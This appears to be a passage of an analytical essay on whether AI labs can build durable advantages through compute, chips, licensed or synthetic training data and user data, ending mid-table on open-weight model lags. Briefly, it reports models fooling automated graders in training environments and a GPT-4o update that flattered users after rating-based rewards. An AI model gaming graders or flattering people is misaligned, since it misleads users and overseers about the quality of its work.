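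EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Amodei described planning for low growth, near the 10th percentile of what the company thought possible. In inventory theory, the cheapest plan is to buy enough capacity to meet demand with probability u/(u + o), where u is the cost of having one unit too few and o is the cost of having one too many. If that probability is 10%, o must be nine times u, so Amodei was treating excess capacity as far more dangerous than a shortage. Because of that caution, Anthropic had to buy expensive short-term compute in 2026. The same caution is a reason to doubt that its later commitments are reckless, although they are now so large that the company has less room for error.

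### How long chips stay useful

A chip's useful life determines how much of its cost the owner must recover each year. At the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier, the owner must recover $1.52 an hour over three years, or $0.76 an hour over six. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the owner appears to earn $0.48 an hour before other costs in the first case and $1.24 in the second, about 2.6 times as much.

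In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the hyperscalers of overstating their profits by assuming their chips would last too long. Nvidia releases better chips every year or two, and Burry argued that two to three years was a more realistic life than the five or six the companies were using. Nvidia replied that customers still ran much older chips at high utilisation. The hyperscalers also disagreed with one another. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

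Burry and Nvidia can both be right, because a chip can keep working long after its best earning years. If rent starts at $2 an hour and falls 23% a year, the chip earns 69% of its six-year income in the first three years, but an owner who spreads the cost evenly over six years has recorded only half the cost by then, which supports Burry. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling uses perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, which costs about 11 cents an hour at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Rent would take about eleven years to fall that low, so the owner has reason to keep the chip running well past six years, which supports Nvidia.

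A shortage of power can shorten a chip's useful life. If a data centre cannot get more electricity, each old chip uses power that a newer one would use to do more work, so the owner may replace it while it is still profitable. A shortage of chips lengthens that life. xAI, then a separate company and now part of SpaceX, began building Colossus 1 in 2024, and Anthropic still wanted all of it in 2026, which is evidence against a two-year life. But it is weak evidence of what those chips will earn in 2029, when supply may have caught up.

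### Access decided by governments

Some buyers cannot get the best chips at any price. The United States has restricted exports of leading AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed the H800, the chip DeepSeek used for V3, to comply with the first version of the rules, but the US government banned its export to China in October 2023. Chinese labs could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, since this did not involve importing them.

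A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts that route. Advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The effect will depend on how many licences the US government grants and how well it can trace who is using a data centre.

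US export controls on chips raise costs for DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, but they protect all American labs, so they give Anthropic no advantage over OpenAI or Google. No lab decides the policy, and a later administration could loosen it. The controls may also strengthen Chinese chip makers by guaranteeing them customers.

The restrictions have not kept Chinese labs from releasing strong models so far. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas access entirely. If Moonshot now releases a model every six months, its latest model is three months old on average. With yearly releases, that average would rise to six months, so Moonshot's average lag behind the leaders would grow by about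 three months, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Having less compute might also make the models weaker, which would add to the lag.

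## Judging data bought or made for training

Data that every rival can use gives none of them an advantage, however valuable it is. A publisher can license the same archive to every lab at once, whereas SpaceX cannot use the chips it rents to Anthropic. News Corp has both OpenAI and Meta as partners, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026). Economists call goods like data nonrival because one firm's use leaves just as much for others.

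An owner can still keep others out, by law or by secrecy. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, argue that firms may hoard data because they fear a buyer will use the data to displace them. They also note that data are easier to guard than ideas. Ideas spread when engineers change jobs, while an owner can encrypt a dataset and monitor who uses it. In that respect, data are a better candidate for a moat than the research methods that Sernau saw leaving Google.

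Exclusivity is expensive for the same reason. Suppose five labs would each pay $50 million a year for an archive. Its owner can collect $250 million by selling to all of them, so a lab that wants exclusive access must offer at least that much. That makes sense only if keeping the archive from its four rivals is worth another $200 million a year to the lab. Barber and Denain, who collected the views of 18 people at labs and data startups for Epoch AI's newsletter, found that exclusive contracts for reinforcement-learning tasks cost four to five times as much as ordinary ones, which is roughly the number of rich labs a vendor could otherwise sell to.

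### Six kinds of training data

The table lists the data roughly in order of how hard they are for a rival to copy, starting with the easiest. A rival that cannot get the same data may still be able to make something just as good.

| Kind of data | Main suppliers | Known prices, 2025–2026 | Can a rival get the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone who crawls the web | Free, apart from processing and legal risk | Yes, except where sites block crawlers |
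| Scanned books | Booksellers | The price of a copy plus scanning | Yes |
| Licensed archives | Publishers such as News Corp and the Associated Press | $50 million a year for News Corp's | Usually, because publishers sell to several labs |
| Examples written by experts | Mercor, Surge, Handshake, Turing | Part of the roughly $7 billion a year that vendors receive | No, but it can order similar ones |
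| Practice environments | Startups, the same vendors, labs' own teams | $200 to $2,000 a task | Yes, unless the contract is exclusive |
| Synthetic data | Labs' own models | Mostly the cost of compute | No, but it can make similar data |

News Corp's price comes from Rob Kelly, who tracks AI licences and used to sell magazine archives. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports his findings, including a $250 million, five-year deal between News Corp and OpenAI and a $100 million one between the New York Times and Google. Nearly all the deals announced in 2024 covered training. By Kelly's count, only 40% to 50% of deals now emphasise training, and more of the money pays for material that a chatbot looks up while answering.

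Anthropic's first deal with a news publisher, in November 2026, fits that pattern. It supplied Claude with the Associated Press's polling data on the night of the US midterm elections. The AP had already sold its archive to OpenAI and a live feed to Google. Some buyers still want training rights. MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026) describes Google seeking permissions that would cover training, and Davies (2026) reported in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that Condé Nast had signed a multi-year licence with Meta.

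Will DePue, an engineer who recently left OpenAI, estimated the $7 billion in an essay quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Salience of Data*. The estimate covers everything labs buy from data vendors but excludes work by the labs' own teams. The vendors used to sell mainly examples and ratings written by people, and now sell practice environments too.

A practice environment is software in which a model learns by reinforcement, such as a copy of Excel or a folder of code with a bug in it. Each task has an instruction and an automatic grader that scores the model's attempt. Barber and Denain report that a copy of a simple website costs about $20,000 and a good copy of a product like Slack about $300,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. In September 2025 Anthropic was reportedly discussing spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

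Training a model on a task costs more than buying the task. Mechanize, which sells such tasks, estimates that labs spend about $2,400 of compute on each one. Buying and training on a $200 task therefore costs $2,600, compared with $4,400 for a $2,000 task, so the more expensive task is the better buy if it teaches the model at least 70% more. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* uses this reasoning to predict that labs will soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Mechanize profits if labs believe this prediction, but the arithmetic is sound, and it implies that the labs with the most compute will also pay the most for data.

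Exclusive rights to tasks delay rivals only briefly. At $1,000 each, 10,000 tasks cost $10 million on ordinary terms and about $45 million on exclusive ones. A rival can commission 10,000 similar tasks from another vendor for $10 million, so the extra $35 million delays the rival only by the months it needs to get them written and checked. Those months may matter, because Barber and Denain's interviewees said that quality control was the hardest part of expanding production. Models often find ways to fool the grader, and training on tasks that reward this teaches them the wrong behavior.

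Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI, then a leading data vendor, tested whether a lab could gain an edge by owning a supplier. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that other labs moved their work elsewhere so that Meta could not see which data they wanted most. Scale lost contracts with Google and OpenAI, according to Dataconomy, and competitors such as Surge were ready to take the work. Buying the whole company, an option MBI Deep Dives raises, would probably have driven customers away just as fast, and the experts who write the examples can work for any vendor.

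### Training with and without the data

Whether a dataset gives a lab a durable advantage depends on whether it measurably improves the product, whether a rival can buy or make a substitute, and how quickly the benefit shrinks as the lab adds more data.

A lab can answer all of them by training the same model several times and changing only the data. Every version should get the same amount of text and compute, with ordinary text filling the gap where the dataset is absent. Otherwise the test would mix up the quality of the data with the quantity. The results might look like this:

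| Training data | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 60% |
| With half of the dataset | 64% |
| With the whole dataset | 66% |
| With the best substitute on the market | 65% |

The dataset improves the model by six points, but a rival can gain five of those points by buying data, so the owner's advantage is one point. The gains also shrink as the dataset grows. The first half added four points and the second half only two, so a rival with half as much data would be two points behind.

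A one-point gap is hard to detect because, with 1,000 test tasks, chance alone moves the difference between two such scores by about two points. To detect it, the lab would need roughly 18,000 tasks, or fewer if it gave both models the same ones. Four training runs, each at 1% of the estimated cost of GPT-4.5's, would total about $16 million, though results at that size may not hold for a full-scale model.

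*Stacked from One* (2026), which presents a method for helping models handle longer texts, comes close to the first half of this experiment. The researchers trained their model with and without Books3, a large collection of copyrighted books, and it was worse at predicting text without them. They suspect that professional writing is better organised and contains less noise than other sources. They didn't try a substitute, such as books bought in shops, and predicting text is only an indirect measure of what customers pay for.

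Books3 gave no lab an edge, because the people who released it could not control who copied it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) concludes that several developers trained on books in it. The researchers could extract 32% of Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart* from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 14% from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. Online hosts removed Books3 after allegations of infringement, so a newcomer would have to find another source.

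Evidence on diminishing returns to data comes from outside AI labs. Jones and Tonetti cite a study of Amazon's sales forecasts, which improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on a product and hardly at all with the number of products in its category. If errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, a follower with a quarter of the leader's data makes errors twice as large, while one with 80% makes errors 12% larger. So a data lead can be valuable early on and nearly worthless a few years later, even if the leader keeps collecting.

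Outsiders cannot run these experiments on a lab's private data, but they can compare labs that bought a kind of data with labs that did not. By August 2026 OpenAI had signed more than a dozen licences with publishers and Anthropic had signed none, yet Anthropic's models sold better than OpenAI's in 2026. This is only weak evidence that licensed news adds little to a model, because Anthropic may have trained on much of the same text without paying for it.

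### Copyright as a cost of entry

If courts make newcomers pay for web text that the early labs used for free, copyright would be only a partial barrier to entry in Stigler's sense. Established labs train new models every few months, and they would also have to pay for the text used in each new generation. Their only remaining advantage from the free text would be the revenue and experience they gained while using it.

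A market in licences would still favour rich firms, because a licence is a fixed cost. News Corp's $50 million a year is 0.1% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, but more than a third of MiniMax's disclosed spending on research compute. Collective licences could reduce that disadvantage by letting a small firm deal with many publishers at once. In November, Yahoo became the first customer of one such scheme, which pays publishers according to how an AI product uses their work (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*).

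The largest payment so far was Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved it in July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The settlement covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each. It equaled about twelve days of Anthropic's revenue at its May sales pace, but seven times Z.ai's disclosed spending on research compute.

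Before the settlement, the potential damages were far larger, in theory up to $72 billion, because US law allows up to $150,000 a work. A large company with good lawyers can settle a claim like that, but a small one facing the same risk may never raise the money to start.

Newcomers can obtain books much more cheaply by buying and scanning them. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge William Alsup had earlier ruled in the same case that companies may train on books they bought legally but not on pirated ones. Anthropic was already buying and scanning printed books by then. If a copy costs $30 to buy and scan, 482,460 books cost about $14 million, or about 1% of the settlement. Five million would cost $150 million, which a frontier lab can afford but a firm the size of MiniMax cannot.

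It is uncertain how long that route will stay open. The settlement covers only past copying, so it gives Anthropic no right to train on the books in future. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that it sets no precedent for other companies, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals against it. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) found it still unsettled in November whether training is fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, argues that training is fair use and calls the combined lawsuits against OpenAI the most important chance to settle the question.

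The only appeal court to have ruled on fair use in AI training sided with the owner of the data. Thomson Reuters, the owner of the legal database Westlaw, refused to license its headnotes (short summaries of points of law) to a startup called Ross Intelligence. Ross got them through another company and used them to train a competing search tool. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (opinion by Judge Montgomery-Reeves, September 2026), the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use, partly because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes it as the first US appellate ruling on the question.

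The decision may not apply to the big labs. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, notes that Ross's tool did not generate text and that it competed with Westlaw more directly than chatbots compete with most of the works they learn from. Where the decision does apply, the advantage belongs to the owner of the data, who can refuse to sell. Even then, the advantage may be small. Thomson Reuters itself argued that Ross could have built its product from court opinions it already had, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*. If so, a rival has a good substitute for the headnotes, and owning them does little to protect Westlaw.

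### Is text running out?

DePue argues that labs have entered a "data-limited regime" in which free text from the internet is running out, most useful information is held by companies, universities and governments, and labs will have to buy it or pay experts to create more. DePue expects spending on vendors to grow more than tenfold by 2030, to at least $70 billion a year. Kelly thinks it is wrong to say that models have run out of training material, because people record more of the world each year, for example on phone video.

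Claims about the amount of training data may refer to different kinds of data. More video is not equivalent to more good text, since an hour of phone footage may teach a model little about law or programming. Google also has a head start in video. Users upload about 500 hours of it every minute to YouTube, which Google owns, and Google can limit bulk copying by others. No public experiment has measured how much better that makes Google's models.

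If DePue is right, data become more like compute, because any firm with enough money can buy them. Spending on data would then rise with the size of the market, as in Sutton's theory, and keep small firms out without giving any large lab an edge over the others.

Synthetic data complicate this, because a lab can turn compute into data. The lab has a model attempt a task many times, keeps the successful attempts and trains on them. A model that succeeds in 2.5% of attempts needs about 40 attempts for each usable example, while one that succeeds in 50% needs about two. The better model therefore uses less compute to produce the same amount of training data on that task, because it needs only a twentieth as many attempts.

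That advantage is smaller than it looks. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that a lab may drop a task once its model passes about 70% of the time, since the model has little left to learn from it. The leader then moves on to harder tasks, but a follower can still learn from the easier ones. The follower can also train on text generated by someone else's model. TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches RL environment hub* (2025) describes teams mixing reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 into the late stages of pre-training. Prime Intellect, the startup in the title, runs an open collection of environments that any lab can use.

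From the New World's *Why You're Wrong About AI Data* takes this furthest, arguing that specialised data are the opposite of a moat. OpenAI used human feedback to give ChatGPT its friendly manner, and every major lab soon copied it. The essay quotes the venture investor Martin Casado, who says that an additional piece of data is worth less to a leader than to a challenger.

Casado's venture capital firm, a16z, has also published the opposite view. In *Fruits of the Walled Garden*, Andrusko and Rampell (2025) advise startups to build on data that nobody else has. Their examples are vLex, which spent years collecting and digitising Spanish court decisions, and OpenEvidence, which licenses medical research for a tool that answers doctors' questions.

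The two essays are mostly about different uses of data. A rival can imitate a manner or a skill once it appears in a product, but it cannot get a complete set of court decisions that way. A lawyer needs the one relevant case, so the last few documents may matter as much as the first thousand, and the usual diminishing returns don't apply. Such a collection mostly helps a company whose product looks up documents while answering, and it is a moat only while rivals cannot assemble their own. vLex's rivals could collect the same decisions, given enough years. OpenEvidence's position depends on whether medical publishers will also sell to its competitors, and Andrusko and Rampell do not say whether its licences are exclusive.

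## Judging data collected from users

Usage data, the record of what a firm's customers do with its product, are the proprietary data most likely to protect a leader, if any can. A vendor can sell the same practice environments to every lab, but nobody sells a firm's usage data. The usual argument is that more customers generate more data, which improves the product and attracts more customers. Morningstar sees this data feedback loop at CrowdStrike. Many products have such a loop, but it protects far fewer of them from rivals.

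### What the loop needs

Data collected from users protect a leader only if they are informative, they improve the product before they go stale, the gains don't level off early, and rivals can't learn the same things another way. *Is knowledge power?*, by the economists Hagiu and Wright, describes products that fail at least one of these conditions.

Even a huge store of data may be uninformative. A startup called x.ai (unrelated to Elon Musk's xAI) built a software agent that arranged meetings by email. Its founder argued that Google had no useful data for this, despite owning Gmail and Google Calendar, because no software agent had ever negotiated with people there.

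Smart thermostats soon learn when their owners like the house warm, so the gains from more user data level off early. This helps explain why Nest, the first company to make them, now has strong competitors. Driver-assistance systems may reach 90% accuracy after a moderate number of miles but need far more to reach 99.99%, and the last few points are worth the most because lives depend on them. An evaluator should therefore plot what customers would pay against the amount of data, since accuracy can level off while the value to customers is still rising.

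Other data can replace data collected from users, as happened in speech recognition. Dragon, a dictation program, used to learn each person's voice, so it improved the longer that person used it. Developers then trained systems on existing databases of speech, and these could recognize a new speaker's words with little or no practice. Many firms now offer speech recognition. Language models, which labs pre-train on public text, take this change much further.

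### Hagiu and Wright's model

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, calculate how much better an entrant's basic product must be to overcome a leader's data. An incumbent and an entrant compete for the same customers year after year. Each product has a basic value, s, to which learning adds f(N), where N is the number of years in which the firm has already served the customers. Everyone buys from the firm with the better offer. The entrant wins if its basic product is better by at least

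Δ = (1 − δ) × the sum over j = 0, 1, 2, … of δʲ × [f(Nᵢ + j) − f(Nₑ + j)]

Here Nᵢ and Nₑ are the incumbent's and the entrant's years of experience, and δ is the value today of a dollar received next year. For each future year, the formula takes the value that learning would add if the incumbent kept the customers and subtracts the value it would add if the entrant took them. It then averages these differences over all future years, giving less weight to distant ones.

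Suppose learning adds $6 a year to the value of the product after one year, $9 after two and $10 from the third year on. With δ = 0.9, an incumbent that has finished learning offers an extra $10 every year. An entrant with no data would offer an extra $0, $6 and $9 in its first three years and $10 a year after that, a weighted average of $8.56. So Δ is $1.44, even though the entrant's data disadvantage today is $10. The second row of the table assumes that the added value rises by $1 a year for ten years to reach the same $10. The incumbent has ten years of experience in every case.

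| Value added by learning | Δ if the entrant has no experience | Δ if the entrant has three years |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off after three years | $1.44 | $0 |
| Rises steadily for ten years | $4.14 | $2.30 |

The shape of the curve matters as much as its height. Speed matters too, and the usual account of feedback loops leaves out that faster learning can shrink a leader's advantage. If the first curve took three months to climb instead of three years, Δ would fall to 13 cents, because an entrant could catch up almost at once. A very fast loop protects a leader only if there is always much more to learn.

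An entrant with better methods can win without any data. If it got 20% more value than the incumbent from the same experience, its weighted average would be $10.27, enough to win with an equally good basic product.

In the example, an entrant whose product is only just good enough to win must charge at least $8.56 less than the incumbent in the first year. It accepts the loss because the customers bring data that will make its product worth more later. An entrant needs a bigger advantage than Δ if it can't raise money to cover the loss, or if its product is free, because it then can't cut its price. Hagiu and Wright show that if both prices are fixed at zero, customers compare the products as they are today, and the entrant in the example needs a basic product that is $10 better. Search engines and the free versions of chatbots are close to that case, although a rival can still pay people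 to use its product.

Customers' expectations about one another can also help the incumbent. Cloud software improves while customers are using it, so each customer's choice depends partly on what others will choose. In the example, the entrant needs an advantage of $1.44 if customers always expect one another to stay, but only 49 cents if they would move together whenever it suited them.

All this assumes that learning from one customer improves the product for everyone. When a firm learns only about each customer separately, as with stored preferences, the loop gives it no advantage in winning new customers, though it makes existing ones harder for rivals to lure away.

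### Evidence from sales forecasts and web search

Few researchers have measured real learning curves, because the data belong to the firms. In the Amazon study that Jones and Tonetti cite, by Patrick Bajari and others, only a product's own sales history improved the forecasts much, and with diminishing returns, so the advantage of more data came mostly from having sold something for longer. Language models probably have diminishing returns too, but they probably do benefit from data on other products, because they apply skills learned from one kind of text to another.

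Web search is a closer comparison, since a search engine learns from the results that people click. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, ran an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020 Cliqz took 5,000 queries, from very common to very rare, and answered each using 12 different amounts of its past data, from 0.1% to 100%, while keeping its algorithm fixed. Several hundred people rated a sample of the results without knowing which engine or setting had produced them.

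For popular queries, quality stopped improving at about 20% of Cliqz's data, and the results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, which people typed about once a week, quality was still improving when all the data was used. Cliqz was much worse than Google on these queries, which made up 74% of the traffic. Cliqz, which announced soon afterwards that it was closing, had no more data to add, so the experiment couldn't show whether more would have let it match Google.

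Bing is much larger, and extra data appear to help it less. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used Bing's internal logs to estimate how often people click the top result as a new query becomes more common. Increasing a query's past searches from one to 5,000 raised the click rate by 6.1 percentage points, or about half a point per doubling. They estimated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

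A gain that small would barely affect competition. Allcott and colleagues also ran an experiment with 2,354 desktop users, in which they paid some Google users to switch to Bing and reversed the order of Bing's results for some of them. Bing's share was 3.4 points lower with the reversed results. That difference could be due to chance, but the true effect could also be as large as 9 points. In a simulation based on these results, sharing Google's data with Bing left Google's share of desktop search at 88.9%.

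Exposure to Bing mattered much more. Of the Google users who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, a third kept it when they could later choose freely. Removing every obstacle on the users' side, including inattention and mistaken beliefs about Bing's quality, would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%. Google's default position therefore seems to protect it more than its data do, at least against Bing. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of how much data help is the weakest part of the study, because it rests on new queries and strong assumptions. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google.

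The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest, because they looked at different kinds of rival. Klein and colleagues measured quality at Cliqz, a tiny entrant, and think data sharing is necessary for competition, though probably not sufficient. Allcott and colleagues measured market shares for Bing, an established rival with a great deal of its own data. A lack of data can keep out a firm the size of Cliqz even if it doesn't explain why Google leads Bing.

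Rare queries are less of a problem for language models than for search engines. Search engines rely partly on earlier clicks for the same or similar queries, while a language model can often answer a question that nobody has asked before, using what it learned from public text. User behavior is also harder to interpret with a chatbot. A click on a search result shows roughly what the person wanted, but someone who stops replying to a chatbot may be satisfied or may have given up.

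The shape of Bing's curve may carry over better. If quality rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of data, the gap between two firms depends only on the ratio of their data. A firm with eight times as much data as its rival is three doublings ahead, or about 1.5 points on Bing's curve, and it keeps that lead as long as the ratio holds. The lead is durable but small, and a better model from the rival could easily outweigh it.

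### Facial recognition in China

Usage data matter most when they have no substitute. The Chinese state, for example, has video of faces that private firms cannot collect, and firms that sell facial-recognition software to the police gain access to some of it. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) compared firms whose police contracts came from areas with many high-resolution cameras to firms whose contracts came from areas with few. They counted the new commercial software products each firm registered before and after its contract.

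Firms whose police contracts gave them more data released about two more commercial products over the following three years than firms whose contracts gave them less. They also produced more government software, so the police work did not simply draw engineers away from commercial projects. The two groups had followed similar trends before the contracts, and Beraja and colleagues found that capital, reputation and political connections could not explain the difference. Because all the firms compared had police contracts, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison with firms that had none.

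The study counts products. It doesn't show that they were better or more profitable, or that other firms gave up, so it is evidence that exclusive data lead to innovation but only weak evidence that they create a durable advantage. It also concerns a narrow task for which public data were a poor substitute. A lab with exclusive access to a health service's records might benefit similarly in medicine, but it would probably gain much less in general conversation or common programming languages, where every lab already has plenty of data. The police also let firms apply what they had learned to commercial products, which a lab's business customers usually don't allow.

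### The order to share Google's data

A court case against Google may show what happens when a leader has to give up part of its data. In 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and Android phones. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered remedies. According to a Justice Department brief, they included requiring Google to disclose information about its search index (its database of web pages), share some user data, and supply search results and text ads to rivals. He rejected the sale of the Chrome browser, compulsory choice screens and a complete ban on payments for default placement.

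Mehta reasoned that Google's exclusive deals had brought it queries that might have gone to rivals, so sharing data would take away some of what it had gained illegally. He narrowed the datasets to fit that purpose and left out data on ads. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, he allowed Google's payments to continue because a ban might hurt small browser developers, which depend on the money, and make phones more expensive.

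Mehta showed restraint partly because of generative AI. He thought that well-funded AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than almost any traditional search company had been for decades. He also wanted to stop Google from using the same tactics to win the chatbot market. The remedies therefore bar exclusive distribution deals for the Gemini app as well as for search (Built In, *AI Saved Google From an Antitrust Breakup. But at What Cost?*). Google later asked for looser terms on its AI products, but Mehta refused when he issued the final judgment (May, 2025, *US judge enters final judgment in DOJ search monopolization suit against Google*).

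*Google Must Share Data With AI Rivals* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity among the companies that could receive the data. Rivals must first count as "Qualified Competitors", and Google (2025) told the court that the Justice Department's definition of that term was far too broad. Google also said that letting recipients sell or pass on the data would defeat the remedy's purpose and endanger users' privacy.

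Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department wants the appeals court to uphold the ruling but stop Google from sharing its ad revenue with Apple and others, MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July. The states that joined the case argue that Google otherwise remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the whole verdict overturned, arguing that it competed on merit (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) covers its October filing). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

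Google and the Justice Department are also still arguing before the trial court about how to carry out the remedies. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google says the measures now proposed go beyond what Judge Mehta ordered.

If the order stays in force, it will test the two search studies against each other. Klein and colleagues' results imply that a small engine with Google's data should clearly improve on rare queries. Allcott and colleagues' results imply that market shares will barely change, because most users won't notice the difference. The first thing to measure is therefore how much a recipient's results on rare queries improve from just before it received the data. A stable Google share would not prove that the data were useless, since Google can still pay to be the default.

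Sharing data may also change how hard rivals compete. In Hagiu and Wright's model, an entrant spends heavily to win customers partly because they bring data, so it has less reason to spend if it expects to receive the leader's data. When the entrant's basic product is strong, this can leave customers worse off overall, because they lose the discounts before the shared data arrive. The effect is probably small for search, because Bing offers users only modest rewards.

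### Usage data in AI products

Coding tools get the clearest feedback of any AI product, because developers show immediately whether they want a suggestion. Cursor, a code editor that predicts a programmer's next edit, reported in September 2025 that it was handling more than 400 million prediction requests a day and training its model on which suggestions people accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and saw far fewer unwanted ones.

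Cursor's result is good evidence that usage data can improve a product quickly, but weaker evidence of a durable advantage, because Cursor compared the model only with its own predecessor. The training method also relies on reactions to the current version of the model, which Cursor could collect in about two hours, so old logs add little. A rival needs enough current users, but it doesn't need to match Cursor's history. An investor should ask how many users are enough, which Cursor could estimate by repeating the training with a half or a quarter of the traffic.

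The strongest claims for such loops come from companies that sell them. *Moats Need Models* (Solimano, 2026) is an essay for Applied Compute, which trains custom models for businesses. It argues that every time a user accepts, retries or edits an answer, the product gains a training signal that competitors cannot get by signing up with the same model supplier. Yet the essay's best results relied on data from experts, whom rivals could also hire. DoorDash, a delivery company, cut critical errors in its menus by 30% with a model trained on its experts' definition of a correct menu, and Mercor used a modest set of tasks that experts had labelled.

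Solimano also writes that customers' data are rarely ready for training when they arrive, and that a carefully designed test of whether work is good matters more than the volume of data. If so, a large archive of user activity is worth less than it seems, and much of the advantage comes from knowing how to grade the work.

Feedback from users can make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter people. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes, and that together these had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. People rate what pleases them, which may differ from what helps them, so even a very large number of ratings can train a model to behave in the wrong way.

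Labs' terms limit what they can learn from the customers who pay the most. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people on its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, but it excluded business accounts and API customers. OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to train on consumers' conversations unless they opted out, and not to train on business customers' data by default. Labs therefore have the least access to the data that would be hardest to replace, such as the working files of banks, hospitals and engineering firms.

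Business customers have good reasons to insist on this. Solimano reports that in nearly every conversation, companies say they don't want to give a frontier lab their most proprietary data or the detailed logs that show how their product works. Labs increasingly sell applications themselves, so a company that shares its logs may be training a competitor. With some recent models, customers also can't have the lab delete their data immediately. Applied Compute profits from these worries, but Anthropic expressed the same ones about its cloud suppliers.

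Application companies also see signals that a lab doesn't. A lab that supplies the model for someone else's code editor sees the request and the answer, but it may never learn whether the programmer kept the code. A lab with its own coding agent can find out. That gives OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to build coding tools, and it gives companies like Cursor a reason to train their own models before the labs' tools take their users. Under Applied Compute's contracts, the customer keeps the data and the finished model, so any lasting advantage from them belongs to the customer, not to Applied Compute.

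## Timing how long a lead lasts

Whether a lab gets ahead through chips, data or better methods, its lead is worth only what it can earn before rivals match it. The usual measure of that time is the lag between a leader and a follower reaching the same level of capability. Estimates for the open-weight models of 2026 range from about one month to ten, mostly because researchers measured the lag in different ways.

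### Calculating a lag

A follower's lag is D − T, where D is the date it releases a model and T is the first date on which any leader's model scored at least as high on the same test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this formula to 23 open-weight models, each the best open model at its release.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent example. On 4 November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337 on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a common scale for models released at different times. The first closed model to reach 337 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

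After release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Anthropic had moved on to Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. An investor would most like to know how long followers will take to reach 368, but none has reached it yet, so the investor has to guess from past lags.

### One model, five lags

Moonshot announced an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any previous open-weight model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building web pages) on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' outputs. K3 also cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June.

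Other tests put Kimi K3 further behind. In the table, the Progress Index figure is Raschka's, and the three below it come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

| Test | Kimi K3's result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
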